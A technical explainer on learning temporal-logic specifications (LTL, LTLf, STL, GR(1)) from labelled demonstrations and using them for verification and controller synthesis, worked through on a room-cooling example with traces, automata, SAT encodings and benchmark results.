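# Formal verification and controller synthesis from temporal logic specifications learned from demonstrations

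## Temporal logic, traces and demonstrations

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its requirements. Controller synthesis computes a controller that meets those requirements. Both need a specification, which is a statement of the requirements in a language precise enough for an algorithm to use. Engineers mostly write specifications by hand. In their survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) describe this work as tedious and error-prone, and the shortage of usable specifications as a major bottleneck for formal methods.

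Researchers have built algorithms that learn a specification from recordings of a system's wanted and unwanted behaviour. Many of these algorithms produce a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about order in time, such as "whenever the room is hot, the cooling is on at the next step". Engineers can read such a formula, and verification and synthesis tools can take it as input.

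### From sensor readings to traces

The smallest unit of LTL is the atomic proposition, a yes-or-no fact about the system at one time step. LTL contains no numbers, but most sensors return them, so someone has to choose a threshold that turns each reading into a yes or a no.

The running example is a heating and cooling system that Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, use to test a learning method. It has three atomic propositions. The proposition hot is true when the room temperature exceeds a set threshold, Occ is true when the room is occupied, and AC is true when the cooling is on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 25 °C and that a logger samples the room every ten minutes:

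| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 26.3 °C | 24.6 °C | 23.9 °C |
| People in the room | yes | yes | no |
| Cooling | off | on | off |
| Propositions that hold | {hot, Occ} | {Occ, AC} | {} |

The bottom row is a trace, a finite sequence of time steps, each listing the atomic propositions that hold at that step. Written on one line, it is {hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}{}. A proposition missing from a set counts as false, so the final {} means that the room is cool and empty and the cooling is off. The notation has no mark for a lost reading, so {} can't be used for a step at which the logger recorded nothing.

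Thresholds discard information. Readings of 26 °C and 40 °C both become hot, while 24.9 °C and 25.1 °C fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so a tiny measurement error can change the trace even though a much larger one can leave it unchanged. Thresholds also leave only a small, finite number of possible traces of a given length. Three propositions allow eight different sets at each step, and therefore 512 different traces of three steps.

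### The operators of linear temporal logic

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought temporal logic into program verification. He used the operators F and G to reason about sequential and concurrent programs, including operating systems, which are not meant to halt. A version for finite traces was already in use when De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, named it LTLf and worked out how it differs from the original.

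Both versions share one grammar. Every atomic proposition p is a formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, then so are:

- ¬φ (not φ) and φ ∨ ψ (φ or ψ)
- X φ ("next φ")
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ")

The other common symbols are abbreviations. Conjunction φ ∧ ψ (φ and ψ) and implication φ → ψ (if φ then ψ) abbreviate formulas built from "not" and "or". F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F¬φ, meaning φ is never false.

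The meaning of a formula depends on the step at which one evaluates it. Number the steps of a trace 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the final one, called last. Then, at step i:

- p is true if p belongs to the set at step i.
- X φ is true if i < last and φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true if ψ is true at some step j, with i ≤ j ≤ last, and φ is true at every step from i up to but excluding j.
- F φ is true if φ is true at step i or at some later step.
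- G φ is true if φ is true at step i and at every later step.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0. The next table shows whether one example formula for each operator is true at each step of the trace {hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}{}.

| Formula | In words | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X AC | the cooling is on at the next step | true | false | false |
| F AC | the cooling is on now or later | true | true | false |
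| G ¬hot | the room is not hot from now to the end | false | true | true |
| AC U ¬Occ | the cooling stays on until the room is empty | false | true | true |

The trace satisfies X AC and F AC and violates the other two. The room empties at step 2, so F ¬Occ is true at step 0. But AC U ¬Occ is false at step 0, because the cooling is off then and U requires its left side to hold at every step before its right side first holds. At step 2 the formula is true even though the cooling is off, because the right side already holds.

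### What happens at the last step

The last step of a finite trace has no next step. The condition i < last therefore makes X φ false there for every φ, even when φ is true itself. The formula ¬X true thus holds only at the last step, and De Giacomo and Vardi use it to define a marker they call Last.

This X is known as strong next. Its counterpart, weak next, differs only at the last step, where it is true. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, includes both and gives weak next as X φ ∨ ¬X true. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) uses X! for strong next and X for weak next, so the same formula can be true in one paper and false in another. From here on, X is strong next.

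F and U must also be satisfied before the trace ends. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step trace where a holds at the last step and b does not. At that step, a U b is false even though a holds, because there are no more steps at which b could hold.

Some formulas change meaning between infinite and finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ recurs forever, and F G φ means that from some point on φ always holds. De Giacomo and Vardi showed that on a finite trace both make the same weak statement, that φ holds at the last step. Other formulas keep their meaning, such as G(ψ → F φ), which still says that every ψ has a φ at the same step or later. A formula that fits finite recordings may therefore mean something different for a system that runs indefinitely, so anyone who moves it from one setting to the other has to check its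 meaning.

### The requirement in the running example

The true formula, the requirement that actually governs the heating and cooling system, is

G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC).

The formula means that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the cooling is on at the next step. This form is common, and Andreoni and colleagues list it, as G(A → X B), among the templates of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes.

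The earlier trace {hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}{} satisfies the formula because the implication is true at all three steps. At step 0 the room is hot and occupied, so X AC must be true, and it is, since AC belongs to the set at step 1. At step 1 the room is occupied but no longer hot, and at step 2 it is neither. The condition is therefore false at both steps, which makes the implication true regardless of the cooling.

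The trace {hot,Occ}{Occ}{} violates the requirement. The room is again hot and occupied at step 0, but AC is missing at step 1, so X AC is false at step 0. The implication fails there, and one failure is enough to make a G formula false. This trace differs from the satisfying one by one proposition at one step, so a logger that lost a single reading of the cooling unit would turn the satisfying trace into this one.

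The formula never forbids cooling, so it is satisfied by {AC}{AC}{AC}, where the room is cooled throughout despite being empty and not hot. A trace on which the room is never hot and occupied at once also satisfies it, but gives no evidence about how the cooling should respond. Because X is strong next, a trace can violate the formula simply because the recording ends too soon. In {hot,Occ}{hot,Occ,AC}, the controller responds correctly to step 0, but the recording stops while the room is still hot and occupied. X AC is false at that last step, so the trace violates the formula. It would satisfy the formula if weak next replaced X.

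### Signal temporal logic

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic for real-valued signals. Its basic formulas include comparisons of a signal with a constant, such as x < 6, and its temporal operators carry time bounds. In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković give the example of a circuit signal x whose absolute value must always stay below 6. Whenever a trigger rises, the absolute value must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. In a thesis on STL, Ničković explains that the comparisons turn continuous signals into Boolean ones and serve as atomic propositions. The thresholds are therefore part of the formula, and a learning algorithm can adjust them, whereas an LTL learner receives traces from which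 the numbers have already been removed. With time in minutes, an STL formula similar to the running example would be G((temperature > 25 ∧ Occ) → F[0,10] AC), which requires the cooling to be on within ten minutes. Bathie and colleagues note that researchers in control and robotics prefer STL because its numerical constants capture real-valued behaviour.

### Demonstrations and the learning task

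A demonstration is a recorded trace labelled positive if it shows wanted behaviour and negative if it shows behaviour the system should avoid. The label may come from a person who can judge an execution but cannot write a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a service robot whose user accepts {pickup}{deliver} and rejects {pickup,deliver}. The user wants G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), meaning that each pickup is followed by a delivery at a later step, with no other pickup in between. The rejected trace violates this formula because it has only one step, and X is false when there is no next step. In experiments on learning methods, the labels often come from a true formula that the experimenter has chosen and that is not given to the learner. With labels assigned this way, {hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}{} is a positive demonstration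 for the cooling system and {hot,Occ}{Occ}{} is a negative one.

A sample is a pair (P, N) of disjoint finite sets, where P contains the positive traces and N the negative traces. A formula is consistent with the sample if every trace in P satisfies it and no trace in N does. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, also say that such a formula separates P and N.

Consistency alone is too easy to achieve. Neider and Gavran point out that, for any positive trace and any negative one, a chain of X operators can identify the first step where they differ. Joining these descriptions with "and" and "or" over all the pairs gives a formula that separates the whole sample. This formula essentially lists differences between particular recordings, grows with every new demonstration, and helps little in judging a trace outside the sample. Learners therefore search for a formula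 that is small as well as consistent.

Papers measure the size of a formula in two ways, so sizes from different papers are comparable only after checking which convention each uses. Neider and Gavran count distinct subformulas. Bathie and colleagues count the nodes of the syntax tree, which has one node for each occurrence of an operator or proposition. The tree count is larger when a subformula repeats. Neider and Roy use the example (p U G q) ∨ X(G q), which has six distinct subformulas but eight tree nodes, because G q appears twice. The true formula of the running example repeats nothing, so its size is seven on either count: G, →, ∧, hot, Occ, X and AC. Roy and Huang also use the tree but count a negated proposition such as ¬q as a single node.

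The basic learning task is to find a formula of minimal size that every trace in P satisfies and no trace in N satisfies. Suppose the sample contains only the two traces worked through above. No single proposition separates them, because their first steps are identical. The smallest solutions are X AC and F AC, both of size two. They are not equivalent, and neither includes heat or occupancy. Neider and Gavran note that several non-equivalent smallest formulas can fit one sample, and their algorithm may return any of them.

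More demonstrations narrow the choice of formula. Suppose the sample also includes the positive trace {Occ}{Occ}{}, an occupied room that never gets hot and never needs cooling. Both earlier solutions fail on this trace because AC never holds. No formula of size three fits the enlarged sample, but hot → X AC, of size four, does. It is closer to the true formula, but it still lacks Occ and, without the G, constrains only the first step of a trace. Recovering the missing parts would require recordings of hot, empty rooms left uncooled and of rooms that become hot later.

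## What verification and controller synthesis do with a learned formula

Ebrahimi (2020) compares verification and synthesis in *Linear Temporal Logic*, a set of university lecture slides. Verification takes a formula and a model of an existing system, and returns either "satisfied" or a counterexample. Synthesis takes only the formula, and either returns a controller that satisfies it or reports that none exists. Both treat the formula as given, so neither can reveal that it is wrong.

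### Why engineers learn formulas from recordings

The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes two ways of obtaining a specification. A person can supply it, either as a formula or in an easier format, such as structured English, that software converts into a formula. The alternative is to learn it from examples.

Language models have made the first way easier. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to turn requirement documents into LTL formulas, and reports that aerospace software projects already use it. But this works only where someone has written the requirements down. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) points out that engineers often have execution traces, logs and counterexamples instead of clear documentation.

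Hand-written specifications can also contain mistakes, and *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) reports that flawed specifications have led to serious software failures in many cases.

### How often people misread formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew LTL. Students got 47% of their answers wrong when turning English sentences into formulas, and researchers got 28% wrong. Turning a formula into English was easier, with error rates of 23% to 24% for students and 15% for researchers.

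The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G, while readers assumed a G that was not there. One test formula meant that if a red light is on at the first step, it is on again three steps later, but several people read it as a rule for every step. The formula hot → X AC, learned from three demonstrations in the running example, is also missing its G, so a reviewer could easily read it as applying whenever the room is hot and approve it.

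Specialists in finite traces do no better. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested 24 people on LTLf, mostly attendees of a research symposium on the subject. About 34% of the formulas the participants wrote and 20% of their descriptions were wrong.

Some of these mistakes may come from ambiguity in English. "The door will open when you approach" can describe one occasion or a standing rule, and only the standing rule needs the G operator. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon re-examined the 2022 data and linked 12 of 15 researcher mistakes and 12 of 25 student mistakes to ambiguities of this kind. Gordon concedes that some of these mistakes may have been random slips.

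A person who approves a learned formula has to judge every behaviour it allows, which is harder than translating it. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people a position in a simple game of capture the flag and an STL specification for one team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference.

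The errors were also mostly dangerous ones, since participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but were usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were just as confident when wrong as when right. The game was new to everyone and the stakes were small, so the 45% doesn't carry over directly to engineers who know their own system. Even so, the result weakens a standard argument for learning temporal logic formulas, which is that people can inspect them. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on people other than the authors. Engineers who learn a formula don't have to write it, but they still have to read it. To help people read formulas correctly, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) have built an automated tutor around the known misconceptions.

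### Where learned formulas are in use

Recent uses are mostly in research. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) sorts recorded trajectories into behaviours such as "turn left" and "maintain speed". For each behaviour, a neural network learns an STL formula meant to hold on exactly the trajectories in that group. The method then uses the formulas as constraints when it predicts trajectories, so a prediction labelled "turn left" must satisfy the formula for that behaviour. In robotics, *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) connects learning to controller synthesis.

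In *Logic Mining from Process Logs*, Klimek and Witek (2025) derive temporal logic formulas from event logs, including two real ones from healthcare and finance. Their software extracts a workflow model from a log, then translates each part of the model into temporal logic with fixed templates. For two activities in sequence, for example, the template includes G(a → F b), meaning that b follows a. Theorem provers then check whether the formulas are consistent with one another and with stated requirements. The healthcare log records an organisation's procedures, so checking these formulas is not the same as verifying a medical device. The log also contains no negative examples. Neider and Roy note that these may be infeasible or dangerous to collect for autonomous vehicles and medical devices, since each one could involve harm to a person.

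### Model checking step by step

Model checking, a central verification technique, takes a transition system as input. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines a transition system by its states, the transitions between them, its initial states, and a label on each state listing the atomic propositions that hold there. Every run through the states therefore produces a trace of labels.

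Suppose a thermostat program turns the cooling on one step after it detects that the room is hot and occupied, but never runs the cooling for two steps in a row, to protect the compressor. A model of this program needs eight states, one for each combination of hot, Occ and AC. Each state has four successors, because the program determines whether the cooling is on next, while temperature and occupancy may change in any way. The cooling is off at the start.

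The requirement is G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC). The program is meant to run indefinitely, so the checker evaluates the formula over infinite traces. Every step in an infinite trace has a next step, so the problem with the last step of a recording does not arise.

The checker first negates the formula, which turns a question about all runs into a search for one run that violates it. The negation, F(hot ∧ Occ ∧ X ¬AC), means that at some step the room is hot and occupied and at the next step the cooling is off.

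Next, it translates the negation into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one set at a time. Three states are enough here. The automaton starts in *idle*, where no cooling is due. In *due*, the previous step was hot and occupied, so the cooling must be on now. In *failed*, a violation has occurred.

| Current state | Set it reads | New state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | contains both hot and Occ | due |
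| idle | any other set | idle |
| due | AC missing | failed |
| due | contains AC, hot and Occ | due |
| due | contains AC but not both hot and Occ | idle |
| failed | any set | failed |

The checker then combines the automaton with the system model. Each combined state pairs one model state with one automaton state. When the model enters a new state, the automaton reads that state's label and takes a transition. Eight model states and three automaton states give at most 24 pairs.

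Finally, the checker searches all the pairs reachable from the start for one that contains *failed*. For this program it finds one after three steps, on the trace {hot,Occ}{hot,Occ,AC}{hot,Occ}. The room stays hot and occupied throughout. The cooling comes on at step 1 as required, but the compressor rule turns it off at step 2, although the room was hot and occupied at step 1. This trace is the counterexample, and the engineer can see from it which rule to change.

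If the engineer removes the compressor rule, the search runs out of pairs without reaching *failed*. This proves that every run of the model meets the requirement, including runs that nobody has recorded.

Some violations cannot be detected from any finite part of a run. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to each of two offices forever. If it has not yet visited one of them, it still might. For such formulas, the checker searches for a reachable loop that violates the formula, such as one where the robot circles the corridor and never enters the second office.

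### Formulas that are too weak or too strong

If the learned formula implies the true one, a proof that a system satisfies the learned formula also proves that it satisfies the true one. If that implication fails, the learned formula is too weak in some respect, and an unsafe system can pass verification. A counterexample to the learned formula is a real fault if the true formula implies the learned one. Otherwise the learned formula is too strong in some respect, and the checker can reject a safe system. Nobody can test either implication directly, because the true formula is unknown.

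A single learned formula can fail in both ways. A program that turns the cooling on at step 1 and leaves it off from step 2 onwards satisfies hot → X AC on every run, because the formula constrains only the first step. The checker therefore certifies the program, although people may sit in a hot room from step 2 onwards. The checker also reports a violation for the corrected thermostat, which meets the true requirement. If the room is hot but empty at step 0, the thermostat correctly leaves the cooling off at step 1, but the learned formula lacks Occ and so requires cooling anyway.

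The model can also be wrong. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which plans robot behaviour from instructions translated into temporal logic, claims correctness relative to the translated specification, its grounding (the link between the formula's symbols and real objects) and the modelled actions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that a formally valid robot plan can still miss what the user meant by safety, for example when the conditions that should trigger a rule don't match the real surroundings.

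### Reactive synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis constructs a controller that keeps responding to its environment. It first divides the atomic propositions into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the controller sets. In the running example, hot and Occ are inputs and AC is an output.

The synthesis problem then becomes a game. At each step the environment picks the inputs, and the controller responds with the outputs. The controller wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the formula. A strategy specifies the controller's output after any history of inputs, and a winning strategy succeeds against every possible sequence of inputs. Synthesis returns a winning strategy as the controller.

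The automaton for the cooling requirement can serve as the game board. The controller loses if the play enters *failed*, so the algorithm starts by marking *failed* as lost and works backwards. It marks any position from which the environment can force the play into a lost one, and repeats this until nothing changes. From *due*, the controller can avoid *failed* by turning the cooling on, whatever the inputs are. From *idle*, no move leads directly to *failed*. The algorithm therefore marks neither position, and the controller wins from the start. Formulas that require something to happen eventually or repeatedly need a longer calculation, because the controller must also make progress towards its goals.

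The synthesized strategy turns the cooling on in *due* and allows any action in *idle*. One winning controller therefore runs the cooling permanently, without reading the thermometer or the occupancy sensor. This trivial controller needs only one internal state and satisfies the formula while doing little of what the engineer intended. This happens because the requirement does not cover wasted energy. Learning introduced no error, since the formula here is the true one. If the demonstrations came from a system that switched the cooling off in empty rooms, synthesis does not preserve that behavior unless the formula includes it.

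A weaker learned formula allows even more behaviors. For example, X AC is one of the two smallest formulas that fit the first two demonstrations, and synthesis from it may return a controller that cools the room at step 1 and never again.

The same freedom can affect people who share a space with a robot. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025), a robot and a human take turns placing objects on a three-by-three grid. The robot has to keep returning to arrangements in which most cells hold objects and no two objects are neighbours. The human may want to keep returning to arrangements with a full diagonal. Some runs satisfy both goals, but the robot can also settle into a loop that satisfies its own formula but never completes the diagonal.

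### Realizability

A specification is realizable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does. This is a stronger condition than some trace satisfying the formula. For example, many traces satisfy F hot, but it is unrealizable because hot is an input and the environment can keep the room cool forever.

A formula can also be unrealizable because it requires foresight. The formula G(AC ↔ X Occ) requires the cooling to be on exactly when the room will be occupied at the next step. For any fixed schedule of arrivals, some sequence of outputs satisfies the formula. But a controller that doesn't know the schedule can't guarantee this, because after it turns the cooling on or off, the environment can set the next step's occupancy to violate the formula.

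An ordinary learner does nothing to avoid such formulas. It looks for a formula that separates positive from negative traces, and a proposition can do that well whether it is an input or an output. If the room gets hot at some point in every positive demonstration and in no negative one, F hot solves the learning problem but is useless as a specification for synthesis.

### Assumptions and guarantees in GR(1)

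Many control requirements make sense only if the environment cooperates to some degree. A form of LTL called Generalized Reactivity of Rank 1, or GR(1), builds this into its structure. Every GR(1) specification is an implication from assumptions about the environment to guarantees by the system:

(Iₑ ∧ G Sₑ ∧ G F J₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Jₘ) → (Iₛ ∧ G Sₛ ∧ G F R₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Rᵣ)

On the left, Iₑ describes how the environment starts, Sₑ is a rule it always obeys, and each J is a condition it makes true again and again. On the right, Iₛ, Sₛ and the R conditions play the same roles for the system. The components contain no temporal operators of their own, except that the rules Sₑ and Sₛ may refer to values at the next step. The cooling requirement fits this form, with Sₛ as (hot ∧ Occ) → X AC and the other components set to true.

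The restriction makes synthesis much faster. For LTL in general, synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For GR(1), an algorithm by Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar solves a game with N positions in a number of steps proportional to N³ × m × r, where m and r count the recurring conditions on each side. N can still be large, because it grows exponentially with the number of propositions.

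An implication from assumptions to guarantees is true whenever an assumption is false, so the controller no longer has to meet the guarantees once the environment breaks an assumption. If a learner adds an assumption that the real environment doesn't meet, the resulting specification may guarantee nothing in practice.

### GR1MINE and ATLAS

*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents GR1MINE, a learner that searches only for formulas of this form. It fixes the temporal operators in advance and fills in the components using a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of yes-or-no constraints has a solution. It tries small components first and returns the first specification that separates the positive traces from the negative ones. It is also given the division into inputs and outputs.

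Their comparison used 120 benchmark specifications. Sixty were GR(1) specifications of hardware such as bus arbiters, taken from the Syntech collection. The other sixty came from SYNTCOMP, a synthesis competition, and were not in GR(1) form. For each benchmark they generated 20 positive and 20 negative traces, each six steps long and ending in a loop so that it represents an infinite trace. Half of each group came from a generator that made the environment obey the assumptions, and the rest came from random sampling. Each learner had three minutes per benchmark on one processor core.

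The competitor was ATLAS, a learner that accepts constraints on the shape of the formula. It ran once with any LTL formula allowed and once with a GR(1) constraint. The table gives the number of formulas each found, with the number of unrealizable ones in brackets.

| | GR1MINE | ATLAS, any LTL | ATLAS, GR(1) only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntech (60) | 60 (0) | 33 (3) | 22 (0) |
| SYNTCOMP (60) | 38 (0) | 18 (9) | 1 (0) |
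| Total (120) | 98 (0) | 51 (12) | 23 (0) |
| Total time in seconds | 5,391 | 14,586 | 19,204 |

All 12 unrealizable formulas required the controller to make an input true. On one buffer benchmark, ATLAS returned F x₁₆, where x₁₆ is a request line from a sender outside the controller. The environment can keep that line false forever, so no controller can satisfy the formula. GR1MINE can use the recurring request only as an assumption, G F x₁₆.

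The rate of 12 in 51 depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Seven of the 12 came from one SYNTCOMP family, sweap, where every formula ATLAS found was unrealizable. On the other benchmarks, the count was 5 in 44. The constraint in ATLAS's GR(1) run allowed only recurring conditions and left out initial conditions and always-rules, so the run's 23 solutions are weak evidence of how a general learner would do with the full GR(1) form.

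The realizable formulas from unrestricted ATLAS were hardly more useful. Kouteili and colleagues describe them as trivial separators, such as F followed by a single proposition or a simple disjunction, from which synthesis produces one-state controllers. In their example, a developer hopes to learn G(a → F b) but receives a ∨ ¬b. Suppose a is a request and b is a grant. The developer wants every request to lead to a grant, but the learned formula requires only that the first step have either a request or no grant. A controller that never grants anything always satisfies this formula, but violates the intended requirement as soon as a request arrives.

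Yet a ∨ ¬b can be a correct answer to the learning problem. It separates any sample in which every negative trace begins with an unrequested grant and no positive trace does. For such a sample, a learner that minimises size will never return G(a → F b), which has size five, because a ∨ ¬b has size four. Small size helps a formula summarise recordings, but it does not make the formula constrain the outputs at the steps where control matters.

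The GR(1) form reduces this problem but does not remove it. For example, the specification G F hot → G F AC is realizable, but permanent cooling satisfies it. The experiment measured whether the learners found a separating formula and whether that formula was realizable, but not whether it matched the benchmark specification, so the 98 realizable formulas cannot be counted as recovered requirements.

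Kouteili and colleagues produced all 4,800 traces behind those results by computer, half with the generator and half by random sampling, and added no wrong labels, faulty readings or lost steps. The 12 unrealizable formulas and the trivial controllers occurred even with correct demonstrations.

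## Learning a formula when every demonstration is taken as correct

An exact learner returns a smallest formula that agrees with every label in the sample. Neider and Gavran built the first one that works without a template for the formula's shape. For a given size n, their learner builds a set of Boolean constraints that has a solution exactly when some formula of size n fits the sample. If a SAT solver finds no solution, the learner increases n by one and tries again. Neider and Roy find very similar encodings in most later learners that use constraint solvers.

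### The formula as a numbered graph

The constraints describe the unknown formula as a graph with n nodes, one for each distinct subformula. Every node has a higher number than its children, and node n, the root, stands for the whole formula. The true formula of the running example, G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC), has seven nodes:

| Node | Label | Left child | Right child | Subformula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
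| 1 | hot | | | hot |
| 2 | Occ | | | Occ |
| 3 | ∧ | 1 | 2 | hot ∧ Occ |
| 4 | AC | | | AC |
| 5 | X | 4 | | X AC |
| 6 | → | 3 | 5 | (hot ∧ Occ) → X AC |
| 7 | G | 6 | | the whole formula |

Three groups of variables describe such a graph. The variable x(i, λ) is true if node i has the label λ, which is a proposition or an operator. The variable l(i, j) is true if node j is the left child of node i, and r(i, j) is true if node j is the right child. In the table, for example, x(3, ∧), l(3, 1) and r(3, 2) are true. The constraints on these variables are:

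- Each node has exactly one label.
- Each node except node 1 has exactly one left child and one right child, both with lower numbers. The learner ignores any child that the label doesn't need, such as the right child of X.
- Node 1 is a proposition, because no lower number is left for a child.

Every assignment that meets these constraints corresponds to an LTL formula, but that formula may not fit the sample. Engineers can add their own constraints to these, for example to require that the formula include a particular proposition.

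### Truth values at each step

Each trace has its own set of variables y(i, t), which record whether the subformula at node i is true at step t of that trace. The label of a node determines how its values depend on those of its children. Neider and Gavran wrote these constraints for infinite traces that end in a repeating loop. The version for finite traces appears in Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*. With j as the left child and k as the right child, it amounts to this:

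| Label of node i | y(i, t) is true exactly when |
|---|---|
| proposition p | p belongs to the set at step t |
| ¬ | y(j, t) is false |
| ∨ | y(j, t) or y(k, t) is true |
| X | t is not the last step and y(j, t + 1) is true |
| U | y(k, s) is true at some step s ≥ t, and y(j, ·) is true at every step from t up to but excluding s |

The remaining operators have similar constraints. Only the final requirement uses the demonstrations' labels. It states that y(n, 0) must be true for every positive trace and false for every negative one. Later methods for noisy data can therefore relax this requirement and keep the rest of the encoding.

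### A sample worked by hand

The smallest formulas that hold on the positive demonstration {hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}{} and fail on the negative demonstration {hot,Occ}{Occ}{} are X AC and F AC. The encoding has no solution for n = 1, because the constraints require y(1, 0) to differ between the two traces, but it has the same value on both, whichever proposition labels node 1.

For n = 2, there are 36 variables: 22 for labels (three propositions and eight operators at each of two nodes), two for children and 12 for truth values. The traces have the same values for hot and Occ at every step, so node 1 has to be AC. The table shows the values at steps 0, 1 and 2, where 1 means true.

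| Formula | Positive trace | Negative trace | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 | no |
| X AC | **1** 0 0 | **0** 0 0 | yes |
| F AC | **1** 1 0 | **0** 0 0 | yes |
| G AC | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | no |
| ¬AC | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 | no |

Operators with two children could only combine AC with itself, which doesn't help. The solver returns either X AC or F AC. An engineer can see the other formula by excluding the first answer and running the solver again. Both formulas are minimal because the solver has already ruled out n = 1.

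### How hard exact learning is

Guaranteeing a minimal formula is computationally hard. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) proves that deciding whether a sample has a separating formula of at most a given size is NP-complete when the formula may contain any number of binary operators. This holds whichever binary operators the logic offers. No algorithm can then solve the problem in polynomial time on every sample unless P = NP. If the number of binary operators is fixed in advance, the LTL problem can be solved in logarithmic memory, and therefore in polynomial time.

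*Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) shows that the learning problem is hard even for very small fragments of LTL. Among fragments without negation or U, any that contains both F and ∧ makes the problem NP-complete, even with an alphabet of three letters. One of the proofs reduces the hitting set problem to learning. In a simplified version, each positive trace contains some events from a long list, and the only negative trace, of the same length, contains none. A formula that mentions no event from some positive trace cannot distinguish that trace from the negative one. A smallest formula therefore has to mention as few events as possible while including at least one from every positive trace. Choosing those events is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

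Neider and Gavran's learner often ran out of time on their larger samples. They therefore added a second algorithm, which learns formulas from small subsets of the demonstrations and combines them in a decision tree. It was much faster, but its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large.

### What faster learners do differently

Many faster learners replace the SAT solver with enumeration and also give up guaranteed minimality. They build formulas in order of size and test each one on the sample. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) presents Scarlet, which enumerates formulas that fix an order of events, such as a robot visiting an office and later a waste container. Scarlet then joins these formulas with "and" and "or". It does not use U. After finding a formula that fits, it keeps looking for smaller ones.

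BOLT, the 2025 tool by Bathie and colleagues, enumerates all kinds of LTLf formulas up to a size of about eight. For each formula, it computes a table of its truth values at every step of every trace. The SAT encoding represents these values as y variables for the solver to find, but BOLT calculates them directly with fast bitwise operations. For example, it gets the row for X AC by shifting the row for AC one place to the left.

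If two formulas have the same table, BOLT keeps only one. In the sample worked by hand, hot and hot ∧ Occ are true at the same steps, so the larger formula is redundant. The true requirement involves both propositions, but the two recordings don't show this.

If no enumerated formula fits, BOLT stops adding temporal operators and only combines formulas with "and" and "or". It keeps the most promising combinations of each size and splits the sample into smaller parts if the search stalls. Bathie and colleagues gave BOLT and Scarlet one minute for each of 15,595 learning tasks. BOLT solved 14,374 and Scarlet solved 11,468. BOLT was more than 100 times faster on about 70% of the benchmarks. An earlier algorithm for graphics processors cannot process traces of 64 steps or more, but it solved more of the tasks it could handle than BOLT did.

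Many enumeration algorithms have no rule for when to give up. *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* (Bordais and Neider, 2025) provides one. If two subformulas have the same truth values on the whole sample, either can replace the other, so a smallest separating formula never needs both. Its size therefore cannot exceed the number of different tables of truth values that subformulas can have on the sample, and a search that passes this limit can stop.

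Roy and Huang (2026) also use enumeration, but to learn a formula from a user's answers to questions. They enumerate candidate formulas once and filter them after each answer, instead of solving a new SAT problem every time.

### Why the learner almost always finds something

None of this speed changes what counts as a correct answer. An exact learner must still fit every demonstration, and it almost always can, because Neider and Gavran's formula that lists the differences between recordings is nearly always available. Let φ(α, β) describe the first difference between positive trace α and negative trace β. If one trace is merely longer, a chain of X operators ending in "true" can express that. The formula joins these descriptions with "and" over the negative traces, and the results with "or" over the positive ones:

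⋁ over α in P of ( ⋀ over β in N of φ(α, β) )

Every positive trace satisfies its own part of the formula, and every negative trace fails at least one condition in each part. The construction works for any sample in which no trace is labeled both positive and negative.

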